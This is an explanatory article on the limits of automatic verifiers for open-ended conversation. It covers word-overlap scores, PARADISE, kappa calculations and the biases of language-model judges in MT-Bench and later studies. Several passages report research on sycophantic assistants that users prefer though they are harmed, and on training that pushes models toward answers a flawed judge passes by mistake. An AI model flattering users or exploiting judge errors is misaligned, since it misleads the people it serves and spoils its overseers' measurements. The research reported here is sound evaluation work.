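# Why language models are hard to use as verifiers of open-ended conversation

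## What a verifier does and what conversation does not give it

A verifier is anything that takes a task and an attempted answer and returns a verdict on whether the answer is acceptable. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on verifiers both to measure how good a model is and to train it. One common training method has the model attempt a task many times and rewards the attempts that pass. For programming and mathematics, a short program can supply the verdict. No such program can tell whether a conversation went well, so developers often ask a second language model to read the conversation and grade it. How trustworthy that grade is depends a good deal on the kind of conversation and on how developers use the grade.

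### Three answers to check

Unit tests are the clearest example of a verifier. A programmer who wants a function that recognises leap years writes down some inputs with the outputs they should produce (2024 yes, 2023 no, 1900 no), and a program runs the function on each input and compares the results. This check is deterministic, meaning that it follows fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same input. It can still miss errors, since a function can pass those three tests and get the year 2000 wrong. For this reason, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing the public tests as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

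A model solving a mathematical problem is usually told to put its final answer in a marked box. A checker then extracts the answer and compares it with a reference answer. This comparison also goes wrong more often than one might expect. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their mathematical meaning and tested four checkers on the rewrites. The most lenient checker accepted 95.2% of them and the strictest 53.8%. Many rejections were due to punctuation, and a full stop after a correct answer was enough to cause one. One checker also accepted 10,001 where the answer was 10,000, because it tolerated errors of one part in ten thousand. Real models do not produce such variants at the same rates, so these percentages are not error rates in practice. But Xin could prove each error without relying on anyone's opinion, because the correct verdict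 was known from how each rewrite was made.

Suppose a friend writes "I lost my job today", and you reply "I'm so sorry. Do you want to talk, or shall I just come round with food?" Most people would find this reply acceptable, but nobody can write down the expected output or rewrite the reply in a way that provably leaves its quality unchanged. For example, adding "these things happen for a reason" might comfort one friend and infuriate another.

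Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, scored their assistant's mathematics by checking for a boxed answer equivalent to the reference, and its code by the share of unit tests it passed. For documents, they measured how many words the text shared, in order, with one reference article. The document score is also deterministic, but it measures resemblance to a single text, which is a poor guide to whether a reply was good.

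### Why the reply to the friend has no deterministic check

Four separate obstacles stand in the way. They are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Many different replies can be valid at the same point in a conversation. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write dialogues that have a goal but no right answer. Language models then wrote an alternative to each next turn, and annotators compared the two versions. In one dialogue, a customer whose printer isn't working asks how to check whether it is the default printer. The script writer's reply names the menu to open on Windows and on a Mac. The model's reply names similar menus, explains which tick mark to look for and adds how to change the setting. One annotator found only some overlap in content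 and a different style, but still marked the model's reply as a reasonable continuation. Variety alone does not rule out a deterministic check. Many different programs can correctly identify leap years, and unit tests can check them all because the results depend on what a program does, not how it is written. Conversation has similar variety but no comparable rule for separating good replies from bad ones.

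The criterion also depends partly on what the other person feels and wants, which their words often don't make clear. The friend may want sympathy, or the name of someone who is hiring, or may have hated the job and want to celebrate. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions that people attached to their own posts with the labels that outside readers gave them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Language models did better than human readers on most emotions, which suggests that agreement was low largely because the text reveals so little. In customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found a similar gap between participants' reports of their own emotions and outsiders' labels, with agreement of about 0.21 on a related scale, Krippendorff's alpha.

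The relevant ability is what psychologists call theory of mind, the capacity to infer what another person believes, knows, wants, intends or feels. They test for it with stories about false beliefs, and the best known is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look for it when she comes back. The right answer is the basket. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is, not where Sally believes it is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this ability develops between the ages of four and six. The test has one right answer because the story includes everything Sally saw, whereas a friend's message doesn't come with an account of everything the friend has seen.

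Some of what is missing could in principle be supplied. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, makes the point with information theory. Every task has a "reliability ceiling", the mutual information between the input and the right output divided by the entropy of the right output. In words, it is the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input resolves. Whatever falls short of 1 splits into two parts:

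1 − ceiling = resolvable gap + subjective gap

More context would close the resolvable gap, but nothing closes the subjective gap, because the correct output there depends on taste or on the reader. Arithmetic has neither gap. Medical diagnosis has only the resolvable gap, since further tests could settle the diagnosis. Majumdar lists open-ended advice among the tasks with a subjective gap.

The reply to the friend seems to have both. Whether the friend wants company tonight is a fact that asking would settle. Zeng and colleagues argue that an assistant should ask when only the user has the missing information, because revising a draft on a guess makes the assistant overconfident. A verifier that reads a finished transcript cannot ask. More facts may not settle whether it would have been better to be frank or gentle. The classification is uncertain, however, because Majumdar assigns tasks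 to classes by argument and the supporting evidence is indirect. Scores on most writing benchmarks level off well below full marks, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near the top. Noisy grading of the writing could produce the same pattern.

A unit test also finishes in seconds, whereas the effect of a reply may not show until several turns later, or until the following week, when a friend does or does not ring again. Replies that please people immediately can harm them later. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found that people trust and prefer a sycophantic assistant even though it makes them less willing to repair conflicts.

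For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice, once by default, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend replies also endorsed the writer's view of who was to blame more than the default replies did, and the therapist replies endorsed it less, yet lay raters found the versions about equally helpful. Chi and colleagues think that such endorsement could contribute to conflict later, but this remains a conjecture because they analysed only the first reply to each post. Anyone who grades a single reply is also unable to see its later effects.

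Finally, competent people disagree, and more context does not always resolve their disagreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many people's ratings of alternative replies to the same open-ended requests, and for some pairs of replies the votes spread almost evenly over all the options. Experts disagree too. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes an automated grader whose agreement with experts, for the same set of verdicts, was 0.83 when matching at least one expert counted as success and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

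### What a judge reads and returns

A judge is a language model prompted to score, pass or fail, or compare conversations or replies. Its prompt contains instructions and the material to grade. Often it also contains a rubric, a list of criteria that the judge marks one by one as met or not met, and sometimes a reference reply, written or chosen in advance for comparison. The designer also chooses how much of the conversation to include. Yan and colleagues give their judge one message and the message before it, which keeps the task simple but prevents the judge from assessing anything that depends on an earlier turn.

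A verifier outputs a score (say 7 out of 10), a pass or fail, or a preference for one of two replies, often with a written explanation. A pass or fail alone discards a lot of information. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives the example of a reply that meets two of three requirements, which gets 0 from a single strict verdict but 2/3 from a judge that marks each requirement separately. The drawback of partial credit is that it rewards incomplete replies. The question given to the judge also matters, because pointing to a specific error is easier than confirming that there are none. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* therefore has its model search a solution for mistakes and relies on the negative verdicts more than on the positive ones.

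Developers use judges in three main ways, and the same mistake has different consequences in each. The most familiar use is evaluation, where a judge grades other models' output so that developers can compare the models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating language models. The judge's random errors partly average out over thousands of gradings.

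A judge can also supply the reward in training, where its errors are more dangerous because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge passes, including answers it passes by mistake. Egashira and colleagues (2026), cited by Xin, studied verifiers in general and found that the pattern of errors matters more than their overall rate, and that systematically passing wrong answers can make training stall or collapse.

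The remaining use of a verifier is to criticise a draft before the model sends it. This is a form of self-correction, where a model revises its own answer with or without outside feedback. The assistant that Zeng and colleagues trained drafts a reply, predicts how the user would respond, and revises the draft if the predicted response sounds dissatisfied. A wrong verdict either leaves a bad draft unrevised or makes a good one worse.

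### Measuring agreement

To check whether a judge is trustworthy, researchers usually have people label a sample of the same conversations and compare the labels. Measured against the human labels, a judge can make two kinds of error. It can pass a conversation that people labeled a failure (a false pass), or fail one that they labeled a success (a false fail).

The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It lumps both kinds of error together. It also has a worse defect, which is that it rises whenever one label is common, whether or not either rater can tell the labels apart. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

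kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. If one rater passes 80% of conversations and another passes 70%, and both assign their labels at random, they will both pass 56% and both fail 6%, so they will agree on 62% by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

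The correction makes a large difference in a November 2026 study by Yan and colleagues. Language models played both the user and the assistant, and the researchers studied which messages attribute a mind to whom. One of their labels records whether a user's message expresses the user's own mental state, as in "I'm feeling optimistic!" Two raters applied this label to 746 messages: a judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and a much smaller and cheaper encoder that the researchers had trained to imitate the judge. The judge marked 23 messages as lacking the trait and the encoder marked 34. Both marked 16 of the same messages, and neither marked the other 705.

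| | Encoder: trait present | Encoder: trait absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: trait present | 705 | 18 | 723 |
| Judge: trait absent | 7 | 16 | 23 |
| Total | 712 | 34 | 746 |

The raters agree on 705 + 16 = 721 messages, or 96.65%, but even a rater that labeled every message positive without reading any would agree with the judge on 723.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. The judge marks the trait as present in 723/746 of the messages and the encoder in 712/746, so by chance both would mark it as present 92.50% of the time and absent 0.14% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 92.64%. Observed agreement is 96.65%, so kappa is (0.9665 − 0.9264) / (1 − 0.9264) = 0.545. The rater that labels everything positive has a kappa of exactly 0.

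The encoder is weak on the rare label, "absent". Of the 23 messages that the judge marked as lacking the trait, the encoder labelled 7 (30%) as having it. If "absent" meant a failed conversation and the judge's labels were human ones, that would be a false-pass rate of 30%. But the same 7 messages are only 1% of the encoder's 712 positive labels, so a false-pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it is a percentage of.

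Another label from the same study records whether the user treats the assistant as having a mind. The two raters disagreed on this label for 63 of the 746 messages, compared with 25 for the first label, but kappa was still 0.82. The judge applied this label to 41% of the messages, so chance accounts for much less of the agreement than it does for the first label.

The table of counts is safer to rely on than any single coefficient. Some researchers consider kappa too harsh when one label dominates. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 on a scale where the ratings were identical 78.6% of the time and never more than one point apart. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its deliberately lopsided samples and reports raw agreement with two alternative coefficients, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume less agreement by chance in such samples. The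 complaint is partly justified, because with so few rare cases a handful of messages can change kappa a lot. Two further training runs of the encoder, which differed only in their random seed, gave 0.528 and 0.676. But on the 746 messages PABAK and AC1 are 0.93 and 0.96, even though this rater missed three in ten of the rare cases. Such high figures hide those misses, which matter because a verifier is there to catch failures, and failures may well be rare.

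These coefficients show whether a judge gives the same verdict again (reliability), but not whether it measures what it is meant to measure (validity). A judge that always picked the first reply, for example, would be perfectly reliable but useless. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that a judge can be reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest score of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias of the 21, which is a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears. Its choices departed from an even split between first and second place by 19 percentage points.

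A verifier can also agree with people and still be wrong, because the people may have missed something. In the emotional-support study by Chi and colleagues, two clinically trained annotators judged whether replies endorsed the writer's view of events. The majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the cases that both annotators identified. Two language-model judges agreed substantially with the trained annotators. If the lay raters had been the only reference, those judges would have been marked down for catching cases the lay raters missed.

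## Comparing a reply with a reference reply

Before language models could act as judges, researchers graded replies automatically by counting the words each reply shared with a reference reply, usually the one a person had given at that point in a real conversation. This check is deterministic and takes very little compute. It came from machine translation, where it worked fairly well. It worked badly for conversation, mostly because of the nature of conversation rather than the way the overlap was calculated.

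### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks or months, while developers changed their systems daily. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed measuring how close a machine's translation comes to one or more professional translations. BLEU takes every run of one, two, three and four words in the machine's output and calculates what share of each also occurs in a reference. It combines the four shares, p₁ to p₄, into one score:

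BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU counts a word as a match only as often as it occurs in a reference. Only two of the seven words in "The the the the the the the" therefore match the reference "The cat is on the mat"; without this limit, all seven would. A brevity penalty lowers the score of output that is shorter than the references, since otherwise the fragment "of the" could get full marks. BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as human raters did. But Papineni and colleagues warned that scores on individual sentences often differ from human judgments, and they relied on the errors cancelling out over a whole test set.

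Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, in 2004. By 2010, according to Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, BLEU was effectively the standard for translation and ROUGE for summarisation. The variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program finds its length by filling in a table. If L(i, j) is the length for the first i words of the reply and the first j words of the reference, then:

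- L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i of the reply is the same as word j of the reference
- L(i, j) = the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1) if it is not

L is 0 when either text is empty, and the last cell of the table gives the LCS. Three formulas turn it into a score:

precision = LCS / number of words in the reply

recall = LCS / number of words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

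Padding a reply lowers its precision and leaving things out lowers its recall. F1 is high only if both are high.

Suppose a customer asks whether a shop is still open. The shop closes at nine, and the reference reply has eight words: "Yes, the shop is open until nine tonight."

| Reply | Correct? | LCS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No, the shop is open until six tonight | No | 6 | 6/8 | 6/8 | 0.75 |
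| Yes, until nine | Yes | 3 | 3/3 | 3/8 | 0.55 |
| It closes at 9 pm, so you have time | Yes | 0 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0 |

The false reply shares "the shop is open until tonight" with the reference and gets the highest score, although the two words it changes are the ones the customer needs. Treating "9" and "nine" as the same word would raise the last reply only to 0.12. BLEU has the same problem and gives the false reply a score of 0.54.

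### How the scores compare with people's ratings

Dialogue researchers adopted these scores anyway, mostly without checking them against human opinion. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) checked them in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, using casual conversations from Twitter and technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. They took 20 conversations from each source and five candidate replies to each conversation. One reply was a random line from elsewhere, three came from dialogue systems, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed too little with the others'.

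Besides BLEU and ROUGE-L, they tested METEOR, which also gives credit for synonyms and shared word stems, and three scores based on word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so two replies can match without sharing a word. The table shows how closely the rankings from some of these scores agreed with the rankings from human ratings (Spearman correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

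| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word embeddings | 0.23 | −0.14 |

When Liu and colleagues split the raters into two random halves, the halves' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both datasets, so there was a consistent human judgment for the scores to match. No score had a statistically significant correlation with the human ratings on Ubuntu. On Twitter, the highest correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when punctuation and very common words were removed, which suggests that much of the agreement came from words that carry little meaning. The scores also dropped when a reply was much longer or shorter than the reference, whereas the human ratings hardly changed.

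An example from the same paper shows why matching synonyms better would not be enough. One speaker asks what to do tonight and the other suggests a movie. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active", and a dialogue system replies "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both replies are reasonable, but they share no words and mean opposite things, whereas two good translations of a sentence should mean the same thing even if their wording differs.

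The embedding scores also rated a bad reply highly: "i'm just so happy for you", in response to a Twitter user who had "never felt more sad". Liu and colleagues think this is partly because the embedding of "happy" is close to that of "welcome", a word in the reference reply.

Each dataset had only 100 replies, too few to distinguish a correlation much below 0.2 from zero, so the Ubuntu result is better read as a weak correlation at best than as no correlation. A defender of BLEU could also object that Papineni and colleagues claimed agreement with human judgments only for averages, not for single replies.

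### Adding more references

Comparing a reply with a reference is difficult because a conversation can have many valid continuations, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an emergency call. The caller reports a break-in, and the reference reply is "When was this break-in?" The operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or say that help is on the way.

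One remedy is to collect more references. Crowdworkers wrote four more replies for each of 6,740 points in DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and each candidate reply's score then came from the reference it resembled most. On 500 replies that people had rated, the correlation between the scores and the ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.22 for ROUGE-L and from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU with runs of up to two words. The highest correlation, for one of the embedding scores, rose from 0.19 to 0.28.

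Gupta and colleagues also reported averages over the whole test set, which are relevant to the defence of BLEU. With one reference, BLEU gave human-written replies a lower average than the replies of three of the four dialogue systems. With several references, the human-written replies scored highest, averaging 0.16 against 0.11 for the best system. Averaging therefore did not make up for having only one reference, but adding references made BLEU more useful for comparing systems. Even with the extra references, two of the embedding scores still ranked a dialogue system above people.

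The improvement levelled off at around eight references, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that four to eight cover enough of the possible replies. That conclusion seems too strong, because the correlation was still low when it stopped rising, and it could equally have stopped because counting words had reached its limit as a method.

A larger dataset supports the less optimistic reading. For DailyDialog++, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, had annotators write five valid replies for each of 19,071 contexts. They then tested how well each score separated valid replies from replies drawn at random from other conversations, which should be easy and where guessing gets 50%. ROUGE-L got 59% right with one reference and 68% with four, even with the pass mark tuned in its favour. BLEU,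 counting matching runs of up to four words, rose only from 51% to 54%.

Sai and colleagues also trained a model, DEB, to read the conversation and decide whether a reply fits, without a reference. DEB was right 88% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 67% when annotators had written the bad replies to reuse words from the conversation. In one of these conversations, a speaker calls push-ups "a piece of cake", and the bad reply offers cake before the gym. Training DEB on such replies as well raised its accuracy to 93%, so a model that reads the context can learn to reject a kind of bad reply it has been trained on.

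Sai and colleagues acknowledge that a context can have far more than five valid replies. No finite list could include them all. Someone who hears "I like dancing and swimming, what about you?" can name any hobby, say they have no time for hobbies, or ask where the other person swims, and can add another sentence to any of these replies.

Adding references also doesn't fix the high scores of false replies. When only the closest reference counts, a new reference can raise a score but never lower it, so "No, the shop is open until six tonight" still scores at least 0.75. A new reference can also raise the scores of false replies that resemble it. If "It closes at 9 pm, so you have time" is added, then "It closes at 6 pm, so you have no time" scores 0.84. One variant, deltaBLEU, subtracts points when a reply resembles known bad replies, but it reached only 65% in the test by Sai and colleagues,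 and no list can include every bad reply either.

### PARADISE: scoring what the conversation achieved

Five years before BLEU, Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T objected in *PARADISE* (1997) that reference answers are tied to one way of conducting a conversation, although many others could complete the task. Their alternative ignores the wording and checks which information the two sides exchanged.

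The example is a telephone service for train times. The task consists of slots, each with a correct value: departure city Torino, arrival city Milano, time of day evening, departure time 8 pm. One system confirms every detail separately and needs 23 utterances. Another confirms details in passing and needs 10. Both conversations end with the right four values, so both succeed at the task. The overall score also takes into account how laborious the conversation was:

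performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

κ measures how well the values exchanged match the correct ones, using a form of kappa that estimates chance agreement from the correct values alone. Each cᵢ is a quantity to be minimized, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repairing misunderstandings. N puts κ and each cᵢ on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. To set the weights α and wᵢ, real users rate their satisfaction after each conversation, and a linear regression finds the weights that best predict those ratings. Developers can then estimate satisfaction without asking users, although Walker and colleagues advise caution in applying the weights to another system or task.

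With invented data for 16 users, the regression gave the formula 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs). The system that confirmed every detail was more accurate but scored lower (−0.44 against 0.44) because it used so many utterances for repairs. Researchers later applied the method to real systems for email, voice dialling and train schedules. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in these experiments PARADISE could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between different groups of users.

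PARADISE needs a task with slots because κ is meaningless unless someone can list the correct values before the conversation starts. The question about the shop has such a slot, the closing time. "Until nine" and "closes at 9 pm" fill it with the same correct value, while "until six" fills it with a wrong one. Comforting a friend who has lost a job has no such slot. The dialogue costs stop making sense too, because extra turns annoy someone who wants a train time but may be what the friend needs. Even for train times, κ is no higher when the system suggests an express instead of a slow train, a limitation that Walker and colleagues acknowledge. By 2021, researchers used PARADISE much less, and mainly as a baseline for newer methods, according to the review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021).

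### Where word overlap survives

Scoring replies by word overlap is still common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU was still the most frequent automatic score in papers on dialogue. Language-model judges, its main successor, appeared in 46% of all the 2025 papers. Yang and colleagues call the persistence of the old scores "metric inertia" and attribute it partly to old datasets with a single reference. In medicine, *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) found that 74 of 113 studies used ROUGE and 60 used BLEU.

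Reference-based scores are easier to defend for translation and summarisation, where a source text limits what a good answer can contain. Reiter argues that even there, grading a text by its resemblance to a human one makes little sense if the system may write better than the human did. Researchers also use the multi-reference datasets to test newer evaluators. *DRE* (2025) uses DailyDialog++ for this, and had GPT-4 write the extra replies that two other datasets lacked.

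Word overlap is also still used as a training reward. Zeng and colleagues use ROUGE-L as the document score when training their assistant, and *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU worked surprisingly well. It tested BLEU on about 900 requests to chatbots, each with two replies and a user's preference between them. With five references written by language models, BLEU picked the preferred reply 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer reply. Large models trained to predict preferences did only slightly better than BLEU. When BLEU was the reward for training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the model's average on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 for a trained reward model and only 35.3 for random rewards.

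These results conflict with the earlier ones less than they seem to, because many chatbot requests call for facts and a particular format, which a strong model's answer supplies and BLEU can detect. When the only reference came from a very small model, agreement fell to 60.9%, worse than judging by length. The method therefore depends on having a model that already answers well, and it rewards other models for resembling that one. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU matched the trained reward models most closely on writing and code, and poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. They did not test it separately on emotional or social conversation.

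## MT-Bench and the rise of the language-model judge

By early 2023, chatbots could attempt almost any request, but developers could not use word overlap or multiple-choice tests to determine which chatbot people would rather use. Meta's LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, scored 47.0 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, scored 52.1. The difference was modest given how strongly users preferred chatbots with such training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) systematically checked whether a language-model judge's preferences matched people's.

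### Questions, votes and prompts

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, from role-play to mathematics. Each question has a follow-up. In one example, the assistant must write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes comparing pairs of answers. The follow-ups are the same whatever the assistant says first, so MT-Bench tests conversation only in a limited sense.

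Chatbot Arena is a public website. In the 2023 version, a visitor typed any question, two models answered it, and the visitor voted for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month, and Zheng and colleagues used a sample of 3,000. These voters had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted, whereas the MT-Bench raters had to imagine what a user would want.

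The main judge prompt contains the question, both answers, and instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, write a short explanation, and then output A, B or a tie. The judge is also told to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. With another prompt, the judge scores a single answer from 1 to 10. This takes fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models.

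For follow-up questions, the judge reads both conversations in full. When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns into separate prompts, GPT-4 sometimes attributed statements to the wrong speaker. In one case a user asked for a plan based on "your second example", and GPT-4 marked an assistant down for not using the other assistant's second example.

### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

The table shows how often two raters gave the same verdict on MT-Bench. If GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was reversed, the result counts as a tie.

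| Raters | First turn, ties included | First turn, ties left out | Second turn, ties included | Second turn, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% | 83% | 91% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The headline result, agreement of over 80%, leaves out ties, so for the first turn it covers 859 of 1,343 comparisons, or 64%. With or without ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person about as often as two people agreed with each other. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 matched the visitor's vote 64% of the time with ties and 87% without. It therefore agreed with the people who had asked the questions about as often as it agreed with people on MT-Bench, although the questions and models were different.

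A judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still fall short of the best possible rate. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, but a judge that answers A agrees with two of the three voters. No judge can agree with individual voters more often than the majority vote does, and with ties included, GPT-4 was about 15 points below that limit.

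When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have contained valid points the raters had missed, but a fluent explanation can also persuade people when it is wrong, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

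These numbers are all dated, since they describe a judge from March 2023 and answers from assistants that were often plainly bad. But agreement is still higher when the two assistants differ more in quality. Here it was about 70% when they were close and nearly 100% when they were far apart.

### Position, verbosity and self-preference

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test is deliberately hard, because two answers from the same model may be equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 99% of the time. Verdicts were also more consistent for mathematics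 questions (86%) than for writing questions (42%).

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and to declare a winner only if both verdicts agree. Another is to ask once with the order randomised, so the bias cancels out over many comparisons. Neither helps the judge tell two close answers apart. Swapping turns an arbitrary winner into a tie, which is less misleading but gives a developer less information. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people stayed about the same.

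Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers even when they are no better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in two. The standard prompt already includes an instruction to ignore length, so using a stronger judge seems to help more than the instruction does.

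Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, was harder to establish. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues drew no conclusion. A controlled test would need the same answer in two models' styles, but rewriting an answer in another style tends to change its quality.

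"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" also found that an answer can mislead the judge grading it. In one example, the task was to find the total cost of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which is $280. An assistant answered $295. GPT-4 listed the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the assistant right, although it got $280 when asked the question on its own. Over ten mathematics questions, each tried in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and used its solution as a reference, but a conversation rarely has a solution that a judge could work out beforehand.

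### Consistency in later judges

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the consistency of thirteen newer models as judges, without using human labels. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders, across 650 questions with six answers each (15 pairs per question). The six answers came from six models of very different ability in the easier set, and all from one model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, in the harder set. The harder set resembles training, where a judge has to choose between several attempts by the same model.

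Their first measure, intra-pair instability, is the share of pairs for which swapping the order changes the verdict:

instability = pairs with inconsistent verdicts / 15

The other measure, weak total order violation, is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that must change for them all to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever order it reads each pair in, no ranking fits its verdicts. Repairing that loop requires changing the verdicts on one of the three pairs in both orders, which adds 2 to the score.

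| Judge | Instability, easier set | Instability, harder set | Order violations, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.098 | 0.331 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.573 | 8.87 |
| People | 0.145 | 0.332 | 6.52 |

Feng and colleagues say that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of cases on the harder set. That fits their figure for Gemini, but their figure for GPT-5-Chat is 44%. The human figures come from 20 graduate students and 50 questions, with different people judging the two orders, so they include disagreement between people as well as inconsistency within one person. Even so, on the harder set, two people's judgments conflicted less often than GPT-5-Chat's own.

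The results also depended on whether judges scored each answer separately or compared answers in pairs. On the harder set, Gemini-2.5-Pro's separate scores matched its own pairwise verdicts only 33% of the time, and GPT-5-Chat's matched 42% of the time.

Among these thirteen models, the less consistent judges tended to be less accurate, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. On the 599 questions with known correct preferences, instability and error rate had a rank correlation of 0.89.

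Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to what they call situational preference, in which the judge's standard changes from pair to pair. For example, a judge might compare three replies to the friend who lost a job: one warm but vague, one practical but curt, and one long and thorough. It might prefer the warm reply to the practical one for its kindness, the practical reply to the long one for getting to the point, and the long reply to the warm one for its useful advice. Each verdict is defensible, but the three form a cycle, so they can't be used to rank the replies.

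To test this explanation, they had the judge write one rubric per question and apply it to all 15 pairs. Instability fell by 16.1% and order violations by 11.0%, which supports the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

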